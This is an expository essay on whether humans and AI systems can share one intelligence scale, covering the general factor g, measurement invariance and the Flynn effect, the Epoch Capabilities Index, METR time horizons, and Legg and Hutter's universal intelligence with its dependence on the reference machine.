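Whether to expect machines' scores on different tests to correlate positively, as people's do, depends on what causes the correlations in people, and factor analysis can't determine that cause. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* quotes van Bork and colleagues' point that any data with a positive manifold, meaning that all the scores correlate positively, will support a general factor model, "whether or not a general factor underlies the data".

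*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses thermometers and economic indices to illustrate two ways of interpreting the factor. The factor may be a cause of the test scores, like the temperature that factor analysis recovers from the readings of several poor thermometers in different places. Or it may only summarise the scores, as an economic index summarises how companies are doing without causing their success.

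Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later candidates for a common cause include the speed of information processing, working memory (holding information in mind while using it), brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that ample evidence shows such things matter, but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause.

If there is a common cause, machines may or may not have it. A computer program has no brain size, but it could have something like working memory, and we might then compare people and programs by how much they have. Working memory would still have to affect the same tasks in both. More of it won't improve the vocabulary test score of a program that looks up definitions in a dictionary. Raw speed and memory are also poor candidates for a scale that includes machines. Pothos and Widdows judge that artificial agents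 already exceed people in both, so computers would have overtaken us on such a scale long ago.

**Overlapping bonds.** Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, showed that the correlations between tests could arise without any general ability. He supposed that the mind has many independent elements, or bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally important bonds and each test uses a random half. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 bonds, so their scores correlate at about 250/500, or 0.5. A single general factor will fit the results of ten such tests, even though only about one of the 1,000 bonds contributes to all ten.

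The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to the theory of overlapping bonds. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although the theory suggests that tests using many bonds should have the highest. Second, some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas the theory would predict general ones. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) question whether these findings are robust.

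If Thomson was right, a group of machines would show a general factor only to the extent that their tasks use the same components. A chess program and a separate translation program may share none. A single neural network may use many of the same components for different tasks, but these may differ from the components people use. Scores on two tests that correlate among people might therefore not correlate among neural networks.

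**Mutualism.** The 2006 paper by van der Maas and colleagues offers an explanation from ecology. Lakes with clean water might also have abundant plants and a variety of animals because each supports the others, without any hidden quality that makes some lakes good. Similarly, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient.

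In their model, the level *x* of each cognitive process *i* grows according to the equation

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum covers every other process *j*. The first term describes growth at a rate *a* that levels off at a limit *K*, which differs from person to person. The second term adds the help from other processes, and *M* sets how strong that help is. Growth stops when *x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ, so a process that receives help ends up above its own limit.

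They simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and drew each person's 16 limits independently. With no help between processes, the final levels were uncorrelated. When they set every *M* to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. Solving the equation shows that each process settles at a level proportional to its own limit plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 limits. This sum is the same for all of a person's processes, so the levels correlate. The sum isn't a single ability, because one person may have a high sum because of memory and another because of language. The correlations remain positive even if some processes hinder others. If help is stronger within groups of processes than between them, the simulated scores also show group factors like those in real data.

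Scores from a single occasion may not distinguish mutualism from a common cause, since some versions of the two models predict exactly the same correlations. Studies of development are more informative. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* used data on 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took part twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and vice versa, and mutualism explained the changes better than *g* theory. This is reasonable evidence that the two abilities support each other at that age, but it covers only those two abilities and doesn't rule out a common cause as well.

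The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that *g* is stable from age three, whereas mutualism should make the correlations grow throughout childhood. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a rebuttal of his main premise and accept that all three explanations may contribute.

If mutualism is correct, the general factor arises largely because abilities support one another as human minds develop. A language model can gain an ability in a way that a growing child can't. For example, engineers can connect it to a calculator, which improves its arithmetic but not its writing. Abilities might still support one another while a model is in training, and a group of models might then show a general factor too. That factor would reflect the limits and interactions in those models, which could be very different from those in human minds.

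### Measurement invariance and rising IQ scores

Comparing two groups on a test requires measurement invariance, which means that the test relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both. Two people with the same ability should then have the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. If we write

score = starting point + loading × ability + error

then both groups need the same starting point and the same loading on each subtest. Suppose two groups are equally able, but one has practised a certain kind of puzzle at school and gains five marks from it. Without invariance, those five marks look like greater ability.

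We can check this condition for two generations of people. In many countries, performance on IQ tests rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who did much to document it. Average IQ stays at 100 only because test-makers periodically restandardise the tests on new samples, as they did for the Wechsler children's scale in 1974, 1991, 2003 and 2014.

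If IQ scores rise three points per decade, an average person from sixty years earlier would score about 82 by the later standard. The average adult of that time probably wasn't as limited in daily life as we would expect from that score. In *Searching for Justice*, Flynn treats the gains as a test of whether IQ is the same as intelligence. More recent changes have varied between countries and kinds of ability, sometimes in direction, so they don't look like changes in a single level of intelligence.

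In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) examined five intelligence tests and found that invariance between generations did not hold. Their data included Dutch results on the adult Wechsler scale from 1967 to 1999, on an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and on a children's test from 1982 to 1993. Some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people in one generation scored higher than equally able people in the other, by the same amount at every level of ability. The rise in scores therefore can't be due entirely to a rise in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

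People may still have become more able in some respects, and the subtests without this bias may allow a fair comparison. But the test worked differently for groups of Dutch people tested only a few decades apart, so it would be surprising if it worked the same way for a person and a computer program. The program may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may fail a reasoning question because it can't read the diagram.

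### IQ tests given to machines

In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a simple program that scored close to the human average on several published IQ tests. It handled common types of question, such as number sequences, but lacked the general abilities of a person with the same score. Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo later argued that IQ tests are not for machines. One reason to agree is that test-makers want questions that distinguish people from one another, so they have little reason to test abilities that almost everyone has, such as following an everyday conversation. A machine may lack these abilities and still score well.

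Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, tried to solve the problem by designing a scale for both. It has 15 subtests, for which 20 psychologists set the weights. In 2014 Liu and Shi tested 50 search engines and 150 people, with these results:

| Test-taker | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 18-year-olds | 97 |
| 12-year-olds | 84.5 |
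| 6-year-olds | 55.5 |
| Google (the best search engine) | 26.5 |
| Baidu | 23.5 |

Five subtests of "knowledge innovation," such as making up a story and finding the odd one out, together carry 60% of the test's weight. Every search engine scored zero on all five. On the other ten subtests, Google scored 26.5 points and the six-year-olds scored 25.5. The large gap between their total scores therefore comes entirely from the innovation subtests.

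Liu and Shi call the result a "General IQ", but it is a weighted score that isn't based on rank in a population. It is also unsuited to the question in their title, because 18-year-olds already score 97 out of 100 and no machine could lead them by more than three points. A modern chatbot that handles speech and images might well get the maximum score, but this would only show that it can answer questions most 18-year-olds find easy.

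Researchers often test language models with puzzles in the style of IQ tests. One such test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the missing piece of a pattern. It has a loading of about 0.8 in people, so a person's score is a good predictor of how they will do on other mental tests. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that puzzles are as informative about language models. They compared models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better in the votes. Puzzle scores were also a poor predictor of performance on practical tasks such as coding. The comparison with LMArena is fairly weak evidence, because voters may reward style as well as ability, but it shows that a high puzzle score isn't enough to predict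 which model people will prefer.

Dhar and colleagues would replace intelligence with generality, which they first define as average performance across a range of tasks. They then argue that an average is not enough, because a system that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. Their second definition counts a system as more general when its successes are spread over a narrower range of difficulty. Under this definition, a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1, and none beyond, has a generality of about 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores about 0.11. The second system can do everything the first can and much more, so this kind of generality can't replace a measure of capability.

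### The case for a general factor

The general factor is still useful for comparing people. Tests like those that *g* summarises predict academic success, job performance, health and longevity, according to research reviewed by Pothos and Widdows. They can do so whether *g* is a cause or an index, just as an economic index can help to forecast unemployment. An employer who can give applicants only one short test has reason to choose one with a high *g* loading.

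In 2024, Gignac and Eva Szodorai tried to extend the idea to machines. They proposed that intelligence is the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully, through perception and cognition in humans and through computation in machines. Requiring novelty is an improvement because it rules out high scores earned by practising the same kinds of question. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the AI systems of the time showed achievement or expertise more than intelligence.

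A shared definition of intelligence doesn't give humans and machines a shared scale. By analogy with *g*, Gignac and Szodorai describe artificial general intelligence as a reflection of the shared variation in AI systems' performance. Researchers have begun to look for a general factor in that performance, but it would rank AI systems against one another, as *g* ranks people. Placing a person and a machine on the same factor would require tasks new to both, and evidence that success on them depends on the underlying ability in the same way for each.

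## Single scores for AI systems, and whether a human can be placed on them

AI models, like people, tend to rank similarly on different tests. A model that leads on a mathematics benchmark usually does well at coding and science too. This makes a single score for each model appealing, and two organisations publish well-known ones. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, combines results from dozens of benchmarks into an index. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task each model can complete. Whether a person could be placed on either scale depends on how the scale works.

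### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A new benchmark may be too hard for nearly every model, and within a few years the best models may have almost perfect scores. This makes old and new models difficult to compare, because they may have no informative test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together. The method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and closely resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

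Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

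Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.97)), or 72%. On WeirdML, the same calculation gives 59%.

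| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone. This method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model X scores 50% on the first while model Y scores 50% on the second. A third model took both, and scored 88% on the first and 50% on the second. Its capability is 2 units above the first benchmark's difficulty and equal to the second's, so the second benchmark is 2 units harder. Y is therefore 2 units more capable than X.

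Real scores don't fit together this neatly. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They found the values that came closest to reproducing all the scores at once.

### What "15 points a year" means

The formula depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's index instead puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

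Ho and colleagues estimate that the best available models improved by 0.55 of their units per year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This is equivalent to about 13 points a year on the index. Their estimate for the period since spring 2024 is equivalent to about 16 points a year.

At a rate of 15 points a year, each year's gain is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A gain of that size would take a model from 20% to 85% on ARC-AGI, but only from 20% to 45% on WeirdML. Because the scale has no true zero, a model that scores 165 can't be described as 10% more capable than one that scores 150.

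Comparing one year's gain with another's requires an interval scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects that these equal intervals come from the choice of the logistic curve.

Ho and colleagues' own results support him. On the logistic curve, raising a benchmark score from 85% to 95% takes three times the gain in capability that raising it from 50% to 60% does. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, on which both rises take the same gain. The two fitted the scores almost equally well, so the data don't show which intervals are right.

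Lewis accepts that a different curve would change the broad picture very little. He is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Around that time, developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many new benchmarks appeared, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If testers began to measure what the new models were best at, the change in tests could explain some of the acceleration.

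Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Another reason for caution is that Ho and colleagues' method for detecting accelerations also found them in 38% of simulations that contained none.

The order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them, although it too depends on what Epoch AI includes. A model's score can shift when new results come in for other models, even if its own results haven't changed. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The weights in the index therefore depend partly on which benchmarks people happened to create.

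### How well one number predicts scores

A single capability number nonetheless predicts benchmark scores well. Ho and colleagues found that R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The estimated rate of progress also changed little when they dropped benchmarks at random.

The predictions are least reliable for models with unusual strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

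Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists test scores beside the index, and some models with similar index values differ greatly on particular tests. Here are four such models' scores on competition-style mathematics problems (OTIS Mock AIME) and a much harder set (FrontierMath). The words in brackets show how much reasoning each model was set to do.

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
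| GPT-5 mini (medium) | 142.0 | 78% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (32K) | 142.5 | 78% | 10% |
| o4-mini (high) | 143.5 | 82% | 17% |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |

In each pair, the model with the lower index value did nearly twice as well on FrontierMath as the other. A more extreme case is Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model specialised for code. Its index value is 84.5, against 98.4 for Llama 2-7B, yet it solved 35% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with Llama's 17%. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field.

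Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be useful, and suggest that others extend it to several dimensions. Burnham (2025), in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, had already looked for a second dimension in nearly the same data. He used principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis, which finds the weighted totals of the scores that account for the most variation. The first component was close to the index. He named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

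### A general factor among AI models

Other researchers have looked for an equivalent of *g* in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes a study by Ilić and Gignac (2024) of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They found positive correlations throughout and a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call this factor general achievement, because it resembled crystallised ability and they found little evidence of fluid ability.

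Krakauer assembled published scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis covers the 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores, compared with the usual 40% to 60% for human tests.

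Krakauer also reports that this share has fallen. The largest fall he reports is from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. Both figures use four benchmarks, but the first covers eight models and the second only four. He calls the later result descriptive, because four models are too few for a significance test. It is weak evidence, because when he shuffled the scores of seven models at random, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and chance would produce such a figure more often with four models.

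A smaller fall, from 92% to 77%, rests on somewhat better evidence, a comparison across all five benchmarks of seven models from the first period with seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers' models becoming more specialised. That may be right, but average scores on these benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores approach the maximum, the real differences between models shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining variation, which weakens the correlations even if the models are no more specialised.

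Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores, after which seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another. However, removing the component tends to produce negative correlations because what remains has to cancel out across the benchmarks. With five benchmarks that contribute about equally, as these did, we would expect an average of roughly −0.25 even without any trade-off.

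The remaining correlations included 0.59 between competition mathematics and advanced science, and 0.53 between school mathematics and coding. This pattern suggests two groups of abilities below the general factor, like the group factors in human tests, but a sample of 19 models is too small to be sure.

### Common ability, or shared training and scale?

A strong general factor would appear even among abilities that had little to do with one another if something else raised them all together. Among children aged 6 to 16, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size because both increase with age. Krakauer's models are a similarly mixed group. The later ones were built with better methods and usually far more training, so they tend to score higher on everything.

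He checked for this by estimating how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date and subtracting the trend. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Release date therefore explains some of the general factor but not most of it.

Release date is only a rough guide to how much training a model had, though, because developers release large and small models in the same month. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Their average estimate, from three families of Llama models, implies that ten times as much computing power adds about nine points to the index. Comparing models of similar size and date would be a fairer test of whether the abilities are connected, but Krakauer's sample is too small for that.

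Even this test would not rule out two other explanations. Most language models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, which may give them the same strengths. Developers also know which benchmarks their rivals report and can work on all of them at once. A company that hires one team to improve coding and another to improve mathematics will produce models that are better at both, even if learning one doesn't help with the other.

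Researchers could separate some of these possibilities by training copies of one model on additional mathematics only and testing whether their coding and writing also improve. If they do, the abilities have something in common, or support one another as they do in the mutualism account of *g*. If only mathematics improves, the correlations come mainly from developers training their models in all of these abilities. The small Qwen model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall score, which shows that at least some training has uneven effects.

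The factor's usefulness for prediction doesn't depend on the answer. If developers keep improving every ability together, a model's index value will still be a good predictor of how it does on a new benchmark. But if shared training explains the factor, that gives us no reason to expect a person's abilities to lie along the same line.

### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. People first do the tasks while METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results:

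chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^α)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when *t* equals *h*. A model with a four-hour horizon and an α of 1 should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

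METR fits the same kind of curve as the one behind the ECI, but it measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the time people need, whereas Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform. METR's tasks also cover a much narrower range, mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

According to Lewis, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes. The second horizon is about two and a half times as long, but that doesn't mean Opus 4.6 is two and a half times as capable. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the advance from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis reasonably finds implausible.

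The same progress can also look steady on the capability index and explosive on the horizon scale. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises roughly in line with its capability score, with an R² of 0.85. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 15 points a year would multiply the horizon by about eight each year. The data alone don't determine which scale gives the right picture of capability.

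Lewis suggests that the explosive growth in the horizon comes partly from how people work. As a task gets harder for someone, the time they need grows exponentially, and a more able person needs a constant fraction of the time that a less able one does. Someone might recall in a second a multiplication fact that a child has to work out, but need weeks for an exam problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour. On this account, the logarithm of the horizon could be the better measure, and progress would again look roughly steady.

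The horizon also depends on how METR combines short and long tasks. About a quarter of the tasks are very short, single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. A small improvement matters more on a long project because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of 20-step projects, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67%. METR fits one curve to both kinds of task, so better performance on short tasks can shorten the estimated horizon. When the data are changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model could therefore do at least as well as another on every task, and better on some, and still have a shorter horizon.

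### Giving a person a score

We could calculate an ECI for a person in the same way as for a model, provided they scored between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks, as Epoch AI requires. MMLU alone has about 16,000 questions, which would take about 267 hours at one minute each, so testers would need to use a sample of the questions from each benchmark.

The harder problem is that the difficulties and slopes come from AI models' scores. Suppose an adult scores 90% on ARC-AGI and 10% on WeirdML. The two benchmarks are equally difficult for models, but the formula gives this person an ECI of 156 from the first score and 118 from the second. The difference is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Combining the scores would still produce a single ECI between those two values, but it would not describe how the person did on either benchmark.

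This is a failure of measurement invariance. Testers could look for it by giving the benchmarks to several hundred people and re-estimating the benchmarks' difficulties from those people's scores alone. If the order of difficulty and the relative gaps matched those found for models, people and models could reasonably be placed on the same scale.

There is already reason to doubt that people's results would fit on such a scale. On SimpleBench, one of the 38 benchmarks, people without specialist training did better than the leading models when the test appeared in 2024. Most of those people would solve few or none of the problems in FrontierMath, while some models were solving a fifth or more by 2025. Ho and colleagues fitted their scale only to AI models, and Epoch AI's published scores don't include a person either.

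Lewis expects that a common factor would be much weaker if people took AI benchmarks and models took IQ tests. He thinks one scale works within each group because human brains are similar to one another, as are language models. Abilities that look uneven to outsiders may look ordinary to those who have them. Lewis suggests that a bat, for example, would find our eyesight impressive and our echolocation terrible.

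A person's time horizon is easier to calculate, since people have already attempted the tasks. Lewis gives a figure of about 1.5 hours for the people METR recruited to time the tasks, meaning they failed about half of those that take a skilled person roughly that long. Opus 4.6's horizon is eight times as long, but this doesn't make it eight times as good at software engineering.

One reason is that the result depends heavily on who does the timing. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its recruits on tasks taken from the engineers' usual work, because they knew the code. If the engineers had set the times, a ten-hour task would have become a one-hour task, and the horizon of a model that could just manage it would have shrunk to match. A person's success also depends on how long they may work and whether they have a reason to keep going when a task becomes tedious. A fair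 comparison would need one group to set the times and another, with a stated time limit and good incentives, to be scored against the model. Even then, it would cover only software and related work, and METR warns against treating its results as a measure of what AI can do in general.

### Profiles instead of a single number

Some researchers would give up the single number. The essay *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* recommends tracking particular milestones and putting examples of models' work side by side to show how much they have improved. This avoids the question of intervals and lets readers judge for themselves which improvements matter. It is less helpful for predicting how a model will do on a task that nobody has tried yet.

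In the *ADELE technical blog*, Zhou and colleagues propose a more systematic alternative. They rate how much each task demands on 18 dimensions of ability, then use a system's results on many such tasks to build a capability profile, with a level on each dimension. For example, a question about an obscure historical event may demand a lot of knowledge but little reasoning, while a logic puzzle may demand mostly reasoning. A model that answers the first kind and fails the second would have a high level on knowledge and a low one on reasoning, whereas a single average would show it as mediocre.

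The ratings also help to show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended. If a supposed test of reasoning mostly demands specialised knowledge, a high score on it is poor evidence that a model reasons well. Zhou and colleagues analyse 14 benchmarks in this way.

Profiles of this kind can include people more easily than the ECI can, because the demands come from rating the tasks, not from which models passed them. A person who attempted enough of the rated tasks could have a profile on the same 18 dimensions. But the ratings would have to predict success equally well for people and machines. If a model often fails at tasks that rate as easy on every dimension, such as counting the letters in a word, then either the ratings are wrong for machines or the list of dimensions is incomplete. And if a person led on some dimensions and a machine on others, ranking them would still require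 weighting the dimensions.

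## Intelligence as average success over all computable tasks

A score that combines several abilities needs weights, and people usually choose both the abilities and the weights with humans in mind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to derive both from the theory of computation instead. They condensed many experts' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this phrase into a formula that covers every environment a computer could simulate.

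### The formula

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. At each step, its environment sends it an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. This continues indefinitely. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, so a tester can set any task by deciding what earns reward.

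In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count can learn that another guess is right more often.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

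Here π is the agent, and the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probabilities of its observations and rewards. *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

*K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, while a string of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter assume a particular reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

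The remaining term, 2^(−*K*(μ)), is the environment's weight. It halves with each additional bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

The environments can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. If a question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

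A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult. If an environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, every agent succeeds in it, however complex it is.

### An order with AIXI at the top

The formula gives every agent one number, so it produces a total order. Unlike an IQ score, the number doesn't depend on how other agents perform, and nobody has to choose a list of human tasks.

Legg and Hutter check the ordering on some simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have earned the most reward after each observation ranks above both. It improves if it remembers two steps instead of one, and again if it plans two steps ahead. They illustrate planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little every turn and climbing earns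 nothing until the agent slides down. Climbing at every opportunity earns more than five times as much in total as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to climb.

These rankings seem right, but they are easy cases, since most of the programs extend the one before. Legg and Hutter concede that more complex agents are usually hard to rank. They also don't know where a person would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might rank not far below us.

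Even if testers could settle that question, the weights would make the result hard to interpret. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits and that of some trivial game takes 20. The trivial game then has 2^980, or about 10^295, times the weight of chess. The weights sum to at most 1, so a finite number of relatively simple environments must account for 99.9% of the total. A person's advantage in law or medicine would count only to the extent that it came from abilities that also help in those simple environments. Legg and Hutter defend the measure by arguing that general learning ability does help in them. That is plausible, but relying on simple environments makes the score a poor guide to who would do better at a job.

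The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts by assigning each computable environment a probability of being the one it is in, based on the same weights, 2^(−*K*(μ)). After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

AIXI therefore maximises the weighted average that the formula calculates. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a proof that AIXI has the highest possible score and describes the result as unsurprising, given the definition. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

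The agent that does best on average also needn't be the best in a particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one controlled by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving software in environments unrelated to driving.

The formula also gives little meaning to claims that one agent is several times as intelligent as another. Some researchers choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. No agent can score as much as 1, so with these weights even AIXI is less than twice as intelligent as the random agent.

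### How the order depends on the reference machine

A program that is short on one reference machine may be long on another, just as some tasks take one line in one programming language and twenty in another. Changing the reference machine therefore changes the environments' complexities and weights. Suppose there are only three environments, in which agent 1 earns rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and agent 2 earns 0, 1 and 1.

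| Weights of the three environments | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.75 |

In this example, changing the complexities from 1, 2 and 3 bits to 3, 2 and 1 was enough to reverse the order, though none changed by more than two bits. Mathematicians' standard reassurance about Kolmogorov complexity is that any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. But real translators may be much longer than two bits. With a 100-bit translator, an environment's weight could shrink by a factor of up to 2^100.

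Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of two agents could depend on the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and still described their measure as objective. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be and concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

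One construction starts with AIXI built on some reference machine, where its first action is, say, "left". In one environment, "left" leads to no reward ever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. A short program can describe this environment, so the sum already includes it. A different reference machine can give it 99% of the weight. On the measure that uses this new machine, the same AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with another action scores at least 0.99. The same method works with any percentage below 100.

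They prove three further results about the order:

- AIXI built with an unsuitable reference machine can score as close as we like to the lowest possible score on the original one.
- Any agent that a computer could run, including one that always does nothing, can score as close as we like to the maximum on some reference machine.
- No agent dominates another across all computable environments.

The first two results rely on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior (a prior is a set of starting probabilities). This prior assigns a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. While AIXI follows the routine, it can't collect evidence against this belief. It leaves the routine only if it expects almost no reward from staying, so it may never learn that the belief is false.

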